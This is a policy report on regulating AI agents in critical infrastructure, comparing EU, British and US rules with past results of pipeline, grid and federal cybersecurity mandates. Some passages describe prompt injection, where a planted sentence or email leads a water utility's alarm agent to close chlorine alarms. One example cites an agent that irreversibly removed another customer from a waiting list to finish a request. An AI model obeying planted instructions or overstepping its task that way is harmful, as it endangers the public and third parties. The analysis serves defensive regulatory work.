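Covered operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against security risks. The directive lists areas they must deal with, including access control, supply chains, staff training and, where appropriate, multifactor authentication. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures. After a significant incident, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

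Every member state must set the maximum fine for "essential" operators at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For "important" operators, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. A large water company with €80 million in turnover could therefore be fined €10 million, since 2% of its turnover is €1.6 million.

A regulator could reasonably decide that a company breaches the duty on access control if it gives an alarm agent an engineer's account. But the directive doesn't mention agents, and the company could argue that its measures were proportionate. Operators won't know whether this is allowed until national authorities publish guidance or decide cases.

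#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk. Its high-risk category for infrastructure covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The category does not include hospitals, banks or railways, although other parts of the Act cover some of their systems, such as medical devices and credit scoring.

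The term "safety component" excludes many systems. For example, an agent that sends water bills is not high-risk just because a water company owns it. The Act's introductory notes give systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component, and exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

In July 2026 the EU changed the definition through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

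The alarm agent probably qualifies, because a wrongly closed chlorine alarm could lead to people drinking unsafe water. A vendor might still disagree. The introductory notes to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, state that the provider determines whether a system is intended to have a safety function. If the vendor denied that the agent was intended to have one, a regulator would have to rely on the consequences of the agent's failure.

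The vendor of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep technical documents, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system resistant to attacks, including inputs designed to mislead the model. These are mostly performance rules. The vendor of an infrastructure system assesses its own compliance, with no outside auditor. The operator must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

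None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amendments moved the date to December 2, 2027. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* confirms that the delay covers infrastructure systems. AI built into certain regulated products has until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Until December 2, 2027, a European water company's alarm agent is subject to NIS2 and national water law, but not to the AI Act's high-risk rules.

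#### The British bill

Britain's existing regulations require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, with fines of up to £17 million. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It would also extend the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and let regulators designate critical suppliers.

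The amendments that the government announced in October 2026 would require reports of serious incidents and near misses. They are also meant to reduce AI-driven risk across essential services and ensure that serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed. Muncaster reported that many details of the plans were still unsettled. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login and identity software, wanted kill switches to be considered for the bill as well.

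Near misses could be the most useful events to report. If a water utility's alarm agent tries to change a chlorine dose and a gateway blocks the command, no customer is harmed, but every other utility with the same product would benefit from knowing. Under NIS2, reporting near misses is voluntary.

Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks said the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how it defines an incident. If it covers only the most advanced models, it could miss an alarm agent that controls the same pumps but runs on a small, cheap model.

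#### American states

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies directly to operators. An organisation that lets an AI system wholly or partly control a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. It can write the policy after the system starts running. A utility could comply without restricting its agent's account, so the law is closer to a documentation requirement than a security standard.

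The better-known state laws bind developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Neither law covers a utility that gives an agent too much access. New York's utility commission can address that problem through its ordinary authority over utilities, as its AI inventory shows.

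States may hesitate to go further. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers unlawful or in conflict with federal policy.

### When only the vendor can fix the flaw

Suppose a planted sentence reliably makes a water utility's alarm agent close low-chlorine alarms. The utility can restrict the agent or switch it off, but it cannot retrain the model. The vendor may not be able to either, if it rents the model from a larger developer.

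A regulator that fines the utility hopes the utility will put pressure on the vendor, but one small customer has little influence. If the vendor has 300 customers that each pay $60,000 a year, and the repair costs $900,000, losing one customer is much cheaper than making the repair. If a binding rule barred all 300 from using the agent until the vendor repaired it, the vendor would risk losing $18 million a year. Rules on operators can therefore change a vendor's behaviour if they apply to most of its customers and those customers can manage without the product.

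The grid standards use this pressure only partly. CIP-013 requires companies with high- or medium-impact systems to plan for vendor risks, including how vendors will notify them of incidents and known vulnerabilities. But the requirement expressly excludes the actual contract terms and whether the vendor keeps to them, so a power company can comply even if its vendor refuses to promise notice of a model change.

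NIS2 requires operators to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, and it also applies directly to many cloud and managed service companies. But the company that trained an agent's model is often a supplier's supplier, so the operator may have no contract with it. Britain's proposed power to designate critical suppliers could cover such a company if enough essential services depended on it. DORA already requires banks to put certain security terms in their technology contracts.

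The AI Act will place more of the burden on vendors than these laws do. Under the 2026 amendments, the vendor of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. That could let the alarm agent's vendor demand details of a new model before installing it.

Responsibility can also shift to the operator. If the water utility sets a general office agent to manage safety alarms, the utility legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor must then supply documents, explain known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One line in the terms of service might be enough, and the utility would then be responsible for a model it can neither inspect nor change. This may have the good result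 of discouraging utilities from using office tools for safety work, but only if they read the terms beforehand.

Another gap concerns products already on sale. According to Cuatrecasas, a vendor that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying AI model always counts as a significant change. If it does, vendors have a reason to keep an old and possibly weaker model in service. If it doesn't, an agent could remain exempt even if it behaves quite differently from the one the vendor first sold.

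The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, fills part of the gap. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, they must also fix vulnerabilities without delay during a product's support period. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will generally also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. But the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover an agent sold purely as an online service, and a change that makes an agent rank alarms badly may not count as a security vulnerability.

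An unannounced model change is therefore the fault these laws handle worst. A short rule could give every operator advance notice of a change and time to keep using the old version, which a large utility may get by contract. It could also require vendors to name the running model on request.

### How long a rule takes

NERC published the review behind CIP-003-11 in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and sent FERC a draft standard on December 20, 2024. FERC proposed to approve the standard on September 18, 2025 and approved it on March 19, 2026, about 41 months after the review. Of those months, 26 passed before FERC received the draft. The approval took legal effect on May 26, but companies have a further transition period before they must comply.

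The grid's standards for data centres have moved much faster. In July 2026 FERC directed NERC to file mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, July 16, 2026). By October 15 the proposed standards had passed their final ballot and gone to NERC's board (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). These standards treat data centres as large users of electricity and don't regulate agents.

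The data-centre standards reached a ballot in three months, but a ballot comes well before approval, so the 26 months that CIP-003-11 took to reach FERC are a fairer comparison than the 41 months to approval. Even so, the data-centre standards moved several times faster. NERC had a head start because it had been studying large computing loads since 2024, and a direct order from FERC gave it a reason to hurry. FERC could order a standard on agents in the same way, but a faster process would leave small companies less time to point out requirements they cannot meet.

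Legislation can be even slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act's infrastructure duties will start more than six and a half years later. The British government announced its bill in July 2024, and it was still pending in October 2026.

A vendor that replaces its model every two months would release about 20 models in the time CIP-003-11 took to win approval. A standard that named a particular defence against prompt injection in 2022 would probably be useless by now, while one that required least privilege would still make sense. The slow pace of rule-making is therefore a reason to write rules about access and results rather than models.

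### The case for waiting

At a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina in September 2026, the US government urged other members not to create new rules for AI, and a White House official said it would also press them not to set up new AI regulators, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Canada's delegation planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". All the members endorsed the resulting non-binding guidelines, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

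Under the guidelines, governments should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". If an agent would save a utility $600,000 a year and a rule makes the utility wait two years for approval, the delay costs $1.2 million in lost savings, minus any harm the agent would have done. This is an argument against making operators wait for approval, but requiring them to give the agent its own restricted account need not delay it by more than a few weeks.

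The wording of the guidelines is also more favorable to regulation than the American campaign for them. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) tells governments to apply existing sector rules where appropriate, prefer performance-based standards and limit new rules to gaps in current law. A regulator could follow these guidelines and still enforce access rules against an operator's agent. It could also require vendors to announce model changes, since existing law largely doesn't require this.

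Europe's delay gives opponents of binding rules better evidence. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that vendors needed and the national bodies that would oversee compliance were late. The official text describes the burden as "heavier than expected". The European Commission had proposed to link the start date to the standards being ready, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates, so vendors may have to comply in December 2027 without finished standards. This is a good reason to be careful with detailed new AI laws, but it has little bearing on general duties such as those in NIS2, which stayed in force throughout.

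Cost is another objection, and it is stronger against some rules than others. FERC estimates in the Federal Register that CIP-003-11 will cost each of 406 small companies about $34,000, with $19,000 going to put the controls in place and the rest to three years of paperwork. FERC did not consider this a significant burden. By contrast, the water utility in the earlier example would spend $350,000 a year to have people approve pump restarts day and night. A regulator could reasonably require restricted accounts everywhere but human approval only for actions that could cause serious harm.

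The administration's alternative is to have AI companies regulate themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The order President Trump signed that day replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), a change of name that gives operators no new security duty.

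In the "Super Intelligence" safety accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the controls should also keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. The agreement took effect without years of drafting, and its signatories can repair flaws that utilities cannot.

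The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Auditors would report to a company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to tell a water utility when it has changed a model. The accord also doesn't cover which account the utility gives its agent. It resembles the chemical industry's original Responsible Care programme with outside auditors added.

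Even the accord's signatories disagree about how far it goes. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually write its measures into law.

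An executive order from June sets out the government's cybersecurity policy in more detail. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order creates a voluntary partnership between the government, AI developers and infrastructure providers to find and fix software flaws, and states that the government does not intend to license models. A draft would have asked developers to submit models for government review up to 90 days before release. The final order cut this period to 30 days after industry representatives objected that the review would slow their products, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports.

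Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported Trump's June order, which sets up voluntary reviews, but said "I would go farther", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He wants Congress to pass a bill he is sponsoring with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and said it would make that kind of reporting and monitoring mandatory. The bill would set up a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI. The programme could reveal flaws in a model before a utility's vendor adopts it, but someone would still have to check what the utility allows its AI agent to do.

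## What binding security rules have changed

Laws written for AI agents are too new to show whether operators secure their agents better when the law requires it, but older cybersecurity rules have had more time to produce results. American pipelines allow a before-and-after comparison because the same agency ran a voluntary security programme and then a compulsory one.

### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

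The TSA, which oversees pipeline security, issued voluntary guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018. Its staff visited companies to check whether they followed the guidelines, but a company could decline. GAO interviewed ten pipeline operators for its December 2018 review of the programme. All ten said they had implemented the parts of the guidelines they considered applicable, and five called the guidelines at least somewhat effective.

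Companies also decided which of their own facilities were critical, and TSA inspected only the facilities they listed. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had listed none. TSA officials said those companies had enough spare capacity to keep running if they lost any one site. Three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies might be taking advantage of vague criteria. For example, one criterion was whether damage to a site could cause "mass casualties", but it did not specify a number.

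TSA had too few staff to inspect many more sites. Its pipeline security staff fell from 14 in 2013 to one in 2014, and had risen only to six by 2018. For five years it had not tracked whether companies acted on the recommendations from its corporate reviews. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations but called GAO's finding of "significant weaknesses" an "unfortunate mischaracterization", according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*.

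By December 2020, TSA had satisfied GAO that its criteria were clearer. Five months later, ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel. The company shut the pipeline for five days. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial had also put off a voluntary TSA security review, a delay its chief executive blamed on the pandemic and an office move. In the month of the attack, an internal assessment found that TSA lacked qualified cybersecurity staff and needed 41% more people for its pipeline work.

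TSA issued its first compulsory directive in May 2021. It required operators of about 100 critical pipelines to report incidents within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protections, some with fixed deadlines, and operators needed TSA's approval to use other methods. ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators* reports that oil and gas groups complained that the rules ignored differences in how pipelines run and use technology.

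In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive to specify required results. Operators had to separate control systems from office networks, restrict access, monitor for intruders and install patches, but they could choose how. Under the 2025 version, as quoted by the industrial security company Dragos (2025), they apply patches according to their own "documented risk-based methodology". Each designated company must still submit a plan for TSA's approval, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026). The access requirements include least privilege and limits on shared accounts, so a pipeline company would find it hard to justify an alarm agent that uses an engineer's login.

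The new duties are better documented than their effect. TSA (2024) has said that it worked with industry to increase the "cybersecurity resilience" of transport, and DHS (2025) described the 2024 amendments as strengthening the directives' "effectiveness", but both agencies were describing their own work. In 2020 TSA set a target that 80% of its cybersecurity assessments should find compliance with the relevant guidelines, but this does not show how many did. Homeland Security's inspector general concluded in 2023 that TSA needed to track operators' compliance with the directives better and follow up on it.

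Good compliance figures would not prove that the directives improved security. The Colonial attack frightened every pipeline company and its insurer, so many companies would have improved without an order. There is no comparison group of similar pipelines that were unaffected by both the attack and the directives. Years without another such shutdown would also prove little, because such shutdowns were already rare before 2021.

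The directives are temporary, and TSA has kept them in force by renewing them. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) proposed a permanent replacement that would also cover railways. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* still describes the rule as a proposal, and it appears to have remained one in December 2026. Pipeline companies have therefore spent more than five years under orders that might not be renewed, which gives them less reason to replace expensive equipment.

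### Grid owners that declared nothing critical

The first cybersecurity standards for the power grid were compulsory, but they shared a weakness with the pipeline guidelines. They required each company to list its "critical assets", meaning facilities whose loss would affect the grid's reliability, and then the computers essential to running them. Each company chose its own method of assessing risk. Most of the remaining standards applied only to the listed computers.

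In April 2009, NERC's security chief told the industry that companies' lists of critical assets looked too short (Assante, 2009, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*). In a survey covering the second half of 2008, only 29% of the companies that owned or operated power plants had identified at least one critical asset, and fewer than 63% of transmission owners had. Assante expected many small companies to have none, but suspected that others had left out assets that qualified.

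The figures do not show how much of the grid went unprotected, because the survey gave a company with one small plant the same weight as a company with many. FERC's chairman, Wellinghoff, explained this three weeks later, but he still called the problem serious in *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter* (Wellinghoff, 2009). He also conceded that FERC had not yet developed a way to measure whether the standards worked. FERC had warned when it approved the standards the year before that they gave companies too much discretion, and it had ordered NERC to add an outside review of the lists.

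Some companies may have produced short lists in good faith. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of its largest single component, and by that standard few plants are critical. Assante argued that this reasoning fails against an intelligent attacker, who can take over equipment at several sites at once and misuse it as well as switch it off.

The rules also gave owners a financial incentive to keep their lists short. Suppose that listing a plant would cost its owner $800,000 a year in compliance, and that each year there is a 5% chance that a reviewer rejects an empty list and imposes a $1 million penalty. Leaving the plant off has an expected cost of $50,000 a year. A manager who is unsure whether the plant qualifies therefore has a strong financial reason to conclude that it doesn't. Larger fines for breaking the other standards would strengthen this incentive, because they would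 make it more expensive to be covered by those standards.

Companies had been starting with an empty list of critical assets and adding to it. Assante suggested that they instead treat every asset as critical until they could show otherwise.

NERC eventually took the choice of method away from companies. Version 4 of the standards set uniform criteria. The ISO/RTO Council (2011), which represents regional grid operators, pointed out that one criterion could still leave a third party to decide whether a power plant was critical. FERC approved version 4 in 2012, but version 5 replaced it before companies had to comply. Since July 2016, version 5 and its successors have placed every covered control system in a high-, medium- or low-impact category, so a company can no longer avoid the rules by declaring nothing critical.

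A company can still save money by rating a system low. FERC's 2026 audits found that several companies had given a low rating to generators that together qualified as medium impact, although nothing published shows whether they did it deliberately. At a large power plant, a control system generally counts as medium impact if it could affect 1,500 megawatts or more. Partly to avoid the stricter rules, some owners have divided a plant's controls into separate networks that each stay below that threshold, which also reduces the damage an intruder can do by breaking into one of them.

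### What grid fines have done

The largest known fine under the CIP standards was a $10 million settlement in 2019 covering 127 violations. NERC did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy. The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation, far less than the $400,000 a year that the water utility's controls would cost in the earlier example. Duke took in more than $10 million every four hours. The company also had to pay for repairs and faced closer attention from regulators, which may have mattered more to its managers than the fine.

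A smaller case more closely resembles the use of an AI agent. In 2018 a utility agreed to pay $2.7 million after a contractor copied its data to a poorly protected server, leaving records of more than 30,000 pieces of equipment on the open internet for 70 days. Penalizing the utility for its contractor's mistake gave other utilities a reason to watch what their suppliers did with access. A utility whose AI agent vendor mishandled control-room data could face the same liability.

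Most CIP violations result in no fine, because regulators let companies fix minor ones without a penalty. This leniency makes sense in a system that depends on companies reporting their own mistakes, but it makes the headline penalties a poor guide to what a typical violation costs.

Outsiders also now have almost no way to judge whether the fines deter anyone. In 2020 the staffs of FERC and NERC decided to stop publishing individual CIP penalty notices because the details could help attackers. The concern is legitimate, since a notice may describe a weakness the company has only just repaired. But a fine can warn other companies only if they hear about it, and the survey of 233 firms described earlier found that managers hear of few penalties even when these are public. Regulators could publish yearly totals by type of violation, without company names, and reveal little to an attacker.

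### Calling an agent an assistant

An operator could avoid a rule on AI agents by deciding that it has nothing the rule covers, as power companies did with the first grid standards. If agents need costly controls and assistants need none, the water utility saves $400,000 a year by describing its alarm agent as "decision support". It could add a button that an engineer clicks before each pump restart and argue that a person now makes every decision, even if nobody reads the request.

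A regulator could apply Assante's suggestion by treating every AI tool as an agent until the operator shows that it cannot act. The operator should show this from the tool's permissions, rather than its name or purpose. If the tool's account can restart a pump, the tool is an agent, even if the vendor sells it as a reporting tool and nobody has yet used it to restart anything.

His point about misuse applies too. The utility might rate its alarm agent as unimportant because engineers could sort alarms by hand if it stopped working for a week. From that rating, the regulator would learn what happens if the agent fails, but not what an intruder could do with it, which may include closing every low-chlorine alarm in the city.

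Version 5's low-impact category suggests another safeguard. Rules could require every AI tool that connects to a control network to have its own account and an entry in a register, and reserve the expensive controls for the dangerous tools. Calling an agent an assistant would then save an operator less work.

Thresholds would need more care than they do at power plants. A utility might split one agent that controls 40 pumps into ten that control four each. If each agent has its own credentials, the split limits the damage an attacker can do with one stolen set, but it helps much less if all ten run on the same model and read the same mailbox, because one planted email could mislead them all.

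### Federal agencies under binding directives

Besides the emergency disconnection orders described earlier, CISA can issue other binding directives to American federal civilian agencies. A directive of November 2021 set up a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting and gave agencies a deadline for fixing each one, usually two or three weeks for recent flaws. Other organisations can use the catalogue but do not have to meet the deadlines, so comparing them with the agencies gives a rough indication of the deadlines' effect.

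Edwards (2024) made that comparison in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, written for Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations during 2023. Federal agencies fixed 63% more of the catalogued flaws on time than other organisations, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, for example, agencies met the deadline in 53.6% of cases and other organisations in 34.2%.

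Neither group repaired flaws quickly. Across all organisations, half of the catalogued flaws were still open after about 175 days, compared with 621 days for flaws outside the catalogue. Much of that difference arose because catalogued flaws tend to be more severe. For flaws of medium severity, being in the catalogue made almost no difference to repair times.

Edwards did not calculate a separate median repair time for federal agencies. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed catalogued flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems that faced the internet. Those figures compare two kinds of flaw within the same agencies, so they don't measure how agencies compare with organisations outside the directive. CISA also has an interest in showing that its directive works.

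The 15-point gap probably overstates the directive's effect somewhat. Edwards found that larger organisations fix flaws faster, and many federal agencies are large. Bitsight could also detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, and only where they were visible from the internet. But state and local bodies seem to have been slower than federal agencies, which suggests that government organisations are not generally fast. The directive probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

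If so, it worked without fines. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise them for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies knew which flaw to fix and by when, a fix was available, and a central body would notice if they missed the deadline. This is similar to the specific warnings that worked well on website owners, except that agencies also had a legal duty to act.

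Agencies complied much less with a later directive on cloud services. Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found in September 2026 that 88 of 102 agencies had missed the June 2025 deadline for putting all the required settings in place, and 78 still hadn't done so by February 2026. The inspector general wrote that there is "no enforcement mechanism" for such directives.

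Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, also reported that CISA cannot compel agencies to comply. That is one explanation for the failures, but the catalogue directive had no penalties either. The auditors' method also affects the count, because an agency passed only if it had met every requirement. For illustration, if a directive had 50 requirements and agencies met each one 97% of the time, 78% of agencies would still fail. Some of the 78 agencies may have been nearly finished and others barely started.

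Government bodies also struggle to secure equipment they have not counted. Ampyx Cyber cites a September 2026 GAO finding that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met the requirements for listing their networked devices, such as building controls. Starks reported in October that a trade group of industrial security companies had asked CISA for a directive on operational technology. The directive would bind only federal agencies, and the group's members sell products that would help agencies comply.

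In June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive with one that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). According to Inside Privacy, CISA attributed the change partly to AI, which is increasing the number of known flaws and shortening the time before attackers use them.

A similar catalogue for AI agents would help with only some of their faults. CISA lists a flaw when it has an official identifier, attackers have tried to exploit it and a remedy exists. A flaw that lets a vendor's gateway accept forged commands could meet all three conditions. But there may be no reliable fix for a model that obeys instructions planted in the text it reads. In that case, agencies could not comply with an order to fix it within three weeks, and CISA would instead have to order them to restrict what the agent can do.

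### British and European evaluations

The British government has reviewed its Network and Information Systems Regulations twice since they took effect in 2018. Both reviews, in 2020 and 2022, concluded that the regulations were improving security, but too slowly. The 2022 review found that just over half of operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their security policies and processes since 2018.

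That result is hard to judge. Operators with strong security in 2018 may have had little to change, and those that did make changes may have been responding to the rise in ransomware over the same four years rather than to the law. The reviews also relied heavily on operators' own accounts, and a revised policy is only paperwork in the sense used earlier.

Incident reports did not show whether the regulations had improved security, because operators had to report an incident only if it significantly disrupted the service. An intruder who spent months inside a water company's network without disrupting the supply would not have appeared in the figures. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would widen the definition of a reportable incident to include those capable of causing serious disruption. If it passes, the number of reported incidents will probably rise, even if security improves.

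ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveys organisations covered by the network security directives about their budgets. Security's typical share of IT spending was 7.7% in its 2021 report, 6.7% in 2022, 7.1% in 2023 and 9% in 2024. About half of the organisations in the 2021 report said the first directive, which countries were supposed to write into law by May 2018, had significantly affected their security.

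The timing of the changes does not fit the view that the directives drove spending. The share fell between the 2021 and 2022 reports, when the first directive had been law for several years, then jumped before most countries had put NIS2 into their own law. Organisations may have been preparing for NIS2, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had also raised fears of cyberattacks. ENISA also surveyed a wider group of sectors in 2024, which may explain part of the rise.

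Spending is also a weak measure of security. Security's share of the IT budget rises if an organisation cuts its other IT spending, even if it buys no extra protection. For an AI agent, the most valuable control may be one of the cheapest. In the earlier example, the restricted account cost $50,000 a year and prevented as many incidents as $350,000 of round-the-clock approvals, but a survey of budgets would give the approvals seven times as much weight.

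### Hospitals that invested before they had to

One study from health care suggests that compulsion can make security spending less effective. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared American healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure with those that invested after one. They used a hazard model, which estimates an organisation's chance of failure at a given time if it has not yet had one. Early investment was followed by fewer failures, but the benefit was smaller where outside pressure, such as regulation, had prompted the investment.

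This may be because a hospital that invests by choice can start with its own worst weakness, while one that must comply with a rule buys what the inspector will check. If the weakness is a shared login on the ward computers and the rule requires encrypted laptops, the hospital may encrypt its laptops and keep the shared login. This supports rules that specify a result, since they leave a hospital freer to address its main risk.

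However, selection could produce the same pattern. Hospitals that invest without being told to probably have better managers and more skilled IT staff, and would suffer fewer failures whatever they bought. Controlling for hospital size or type can remove some of that difference, but good management is hard to measure.

The comparison could be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose willing hospitals have a 3% yearly chance of a failure without the investment and 2% with it, while reluctant hospitals have an 8% chance without it and 5% with it. Investing would prevent three failures a year per 100 reluctant hospitals but only one per 100 willing ones, so a rule that compelled the reluctant hospitals to invest would do more good than the voluntary programme. Voluntary investment would still look better, because the willing hospitals would have fewer failures after investing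 than the reluctant ones.

The study is therefore little help with a regulator's main decision. It compares voluntary investments with investments made under pressure, while a regulator needs to know what reluctant operators would do if nobody compelled them. Many would presumably leave an AI agent on an engineer's account, because the arrangement works and changing it takes effort.

A better comparison is between utilities just above and just below a legal threshold. Water systems serving 3,200 and 3,400 people fall on either side of the threshold in the American water security law, but they should have similar finances, staffing and management. If they restrict their agents differently, the law is probably the reason. The researchers would have to test the accounts themselves and check that utilities just above the threshold had not under-reported how many people they serve.

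## Choosing and combining the instruments

There isn't enough evidence to rank the four instruments, and a single ranking would be of little use anyway. A town waterworks whose AI only sorts alarms needs different treatment from a grid company whose agent can black out a city. A regulator can choose instruments by asking six questions about each kind of agent.

| Question | Reassuring answer, and what it favours | Worrying answer, and what it favours |
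|---|---|---|
| How much harm could the agent do, and how fast? | Little, or slowly: guidance and occasional audits | A lot, before people can react: a binding limit on its access from the start |
| Can someone reverse its actions? | Yes: good logs, with penalties for carelessness | No: compulsory human approval, or a ban on the action |
| Does the operator know the risk? | Yes: penalties if it still does nothing | No: a specific warning or an audit |
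| Can the operator afford the fix? | Yes: a short deadline and a fine | No: a grant or shared service |
| Who controls the fix? | The operator: a rule on the operator | The vendor: a duty on the vendor, or a freeze on its product |
| Can the regulator see violations? | Yes: warnings and fines | No: an inventory and audits first |

The regulator should judge speed by comparing how long the agent needs to cause harm with how long people need to notice and stop it. An engineer who reviews closed alarms every four hours may catch a wrongly closed chlorine alarm before the water reaches customers, but nobody can catch a wrongly opened breaker before the power goes out. A fine can still influence how the operator sets up an agent that acts this fast, but the regulator needs to limit the agent's access before it starts work.

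Operators can easily overestimate how reversible an agent's actions are. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request, and then could not undo the change. Even when an operator can reverse a command, its effects may remain. A utility can reset a chlorine dose in seconds, but people may already have drunk the water. The Five Eyes guidance recommends human approval where errors would have serious consequences, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the guidance's examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

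Ability to pay depends on more than size. The economist Trebbi and colleagues estimated that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory compliance, and that the share peaks at workplaces with around 500 employees. The smallest may spend a lower share because many rules exempt them. A regulator that helps only tiny utilities could therefore miss medium-sized ones that face the full rules with a small compliance staff.

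A fine has little effect if nobody is likely to find the violation. *Regulation enforcement*, a study of American mines from 2004 to 2009, found that higher penalties did not improve safety at the existing inspection rates, but more inspections at those higher penalties significantly reduced accidents. Federal law already required inspectors to visit every underground mine four times a year, so larger fines alone are probably even less likely to improve safety at water utilities that nobody inspects routinely.

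The regulator can get some of the answers from an inventory. New York's order covers 12 utilities and requires them to report each AI system's purpose and "the level of human oversight", according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026). That should help the state's commission pick out agents that act alone, if utilities describe the oversight honestly.

Sometimes the answers conflict, for example when a utility with little money runs a dangerous agent. Tight finances justify giving the utility help or more time, but not leaving the agent with dangerous access in the meantime. A utility that can't afford to run the agent safely can sort its alarms by hand.

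### The enforcement pyramid

The six questions help a regulator choose where to start, but they don't cover what to do if the operator doesn't comply. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes an "enforcement pyramid" for this. In the book's example, the regulator begins with persuasion and moves up only if the operator fails to comply. The next steps are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the operator's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there.

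The approach also requires the regulator to ease off. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) describes stepping back down as desirable once the regulated party cooperates. Every sanction should therefore have a release condition, as a freeze should.

Ayres and Braithwaite gave two reasons for starting gently. Managers who take pride in doing the right thing resent an inspector who treats them as criminals, and may stop trying. Friendly inspectors also learn more. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, coal mine safety directors would take an inspector aside and point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. They did this partly because the inspector could make head office pay, so an agency that never punished anyone would be told about fewer hazards.

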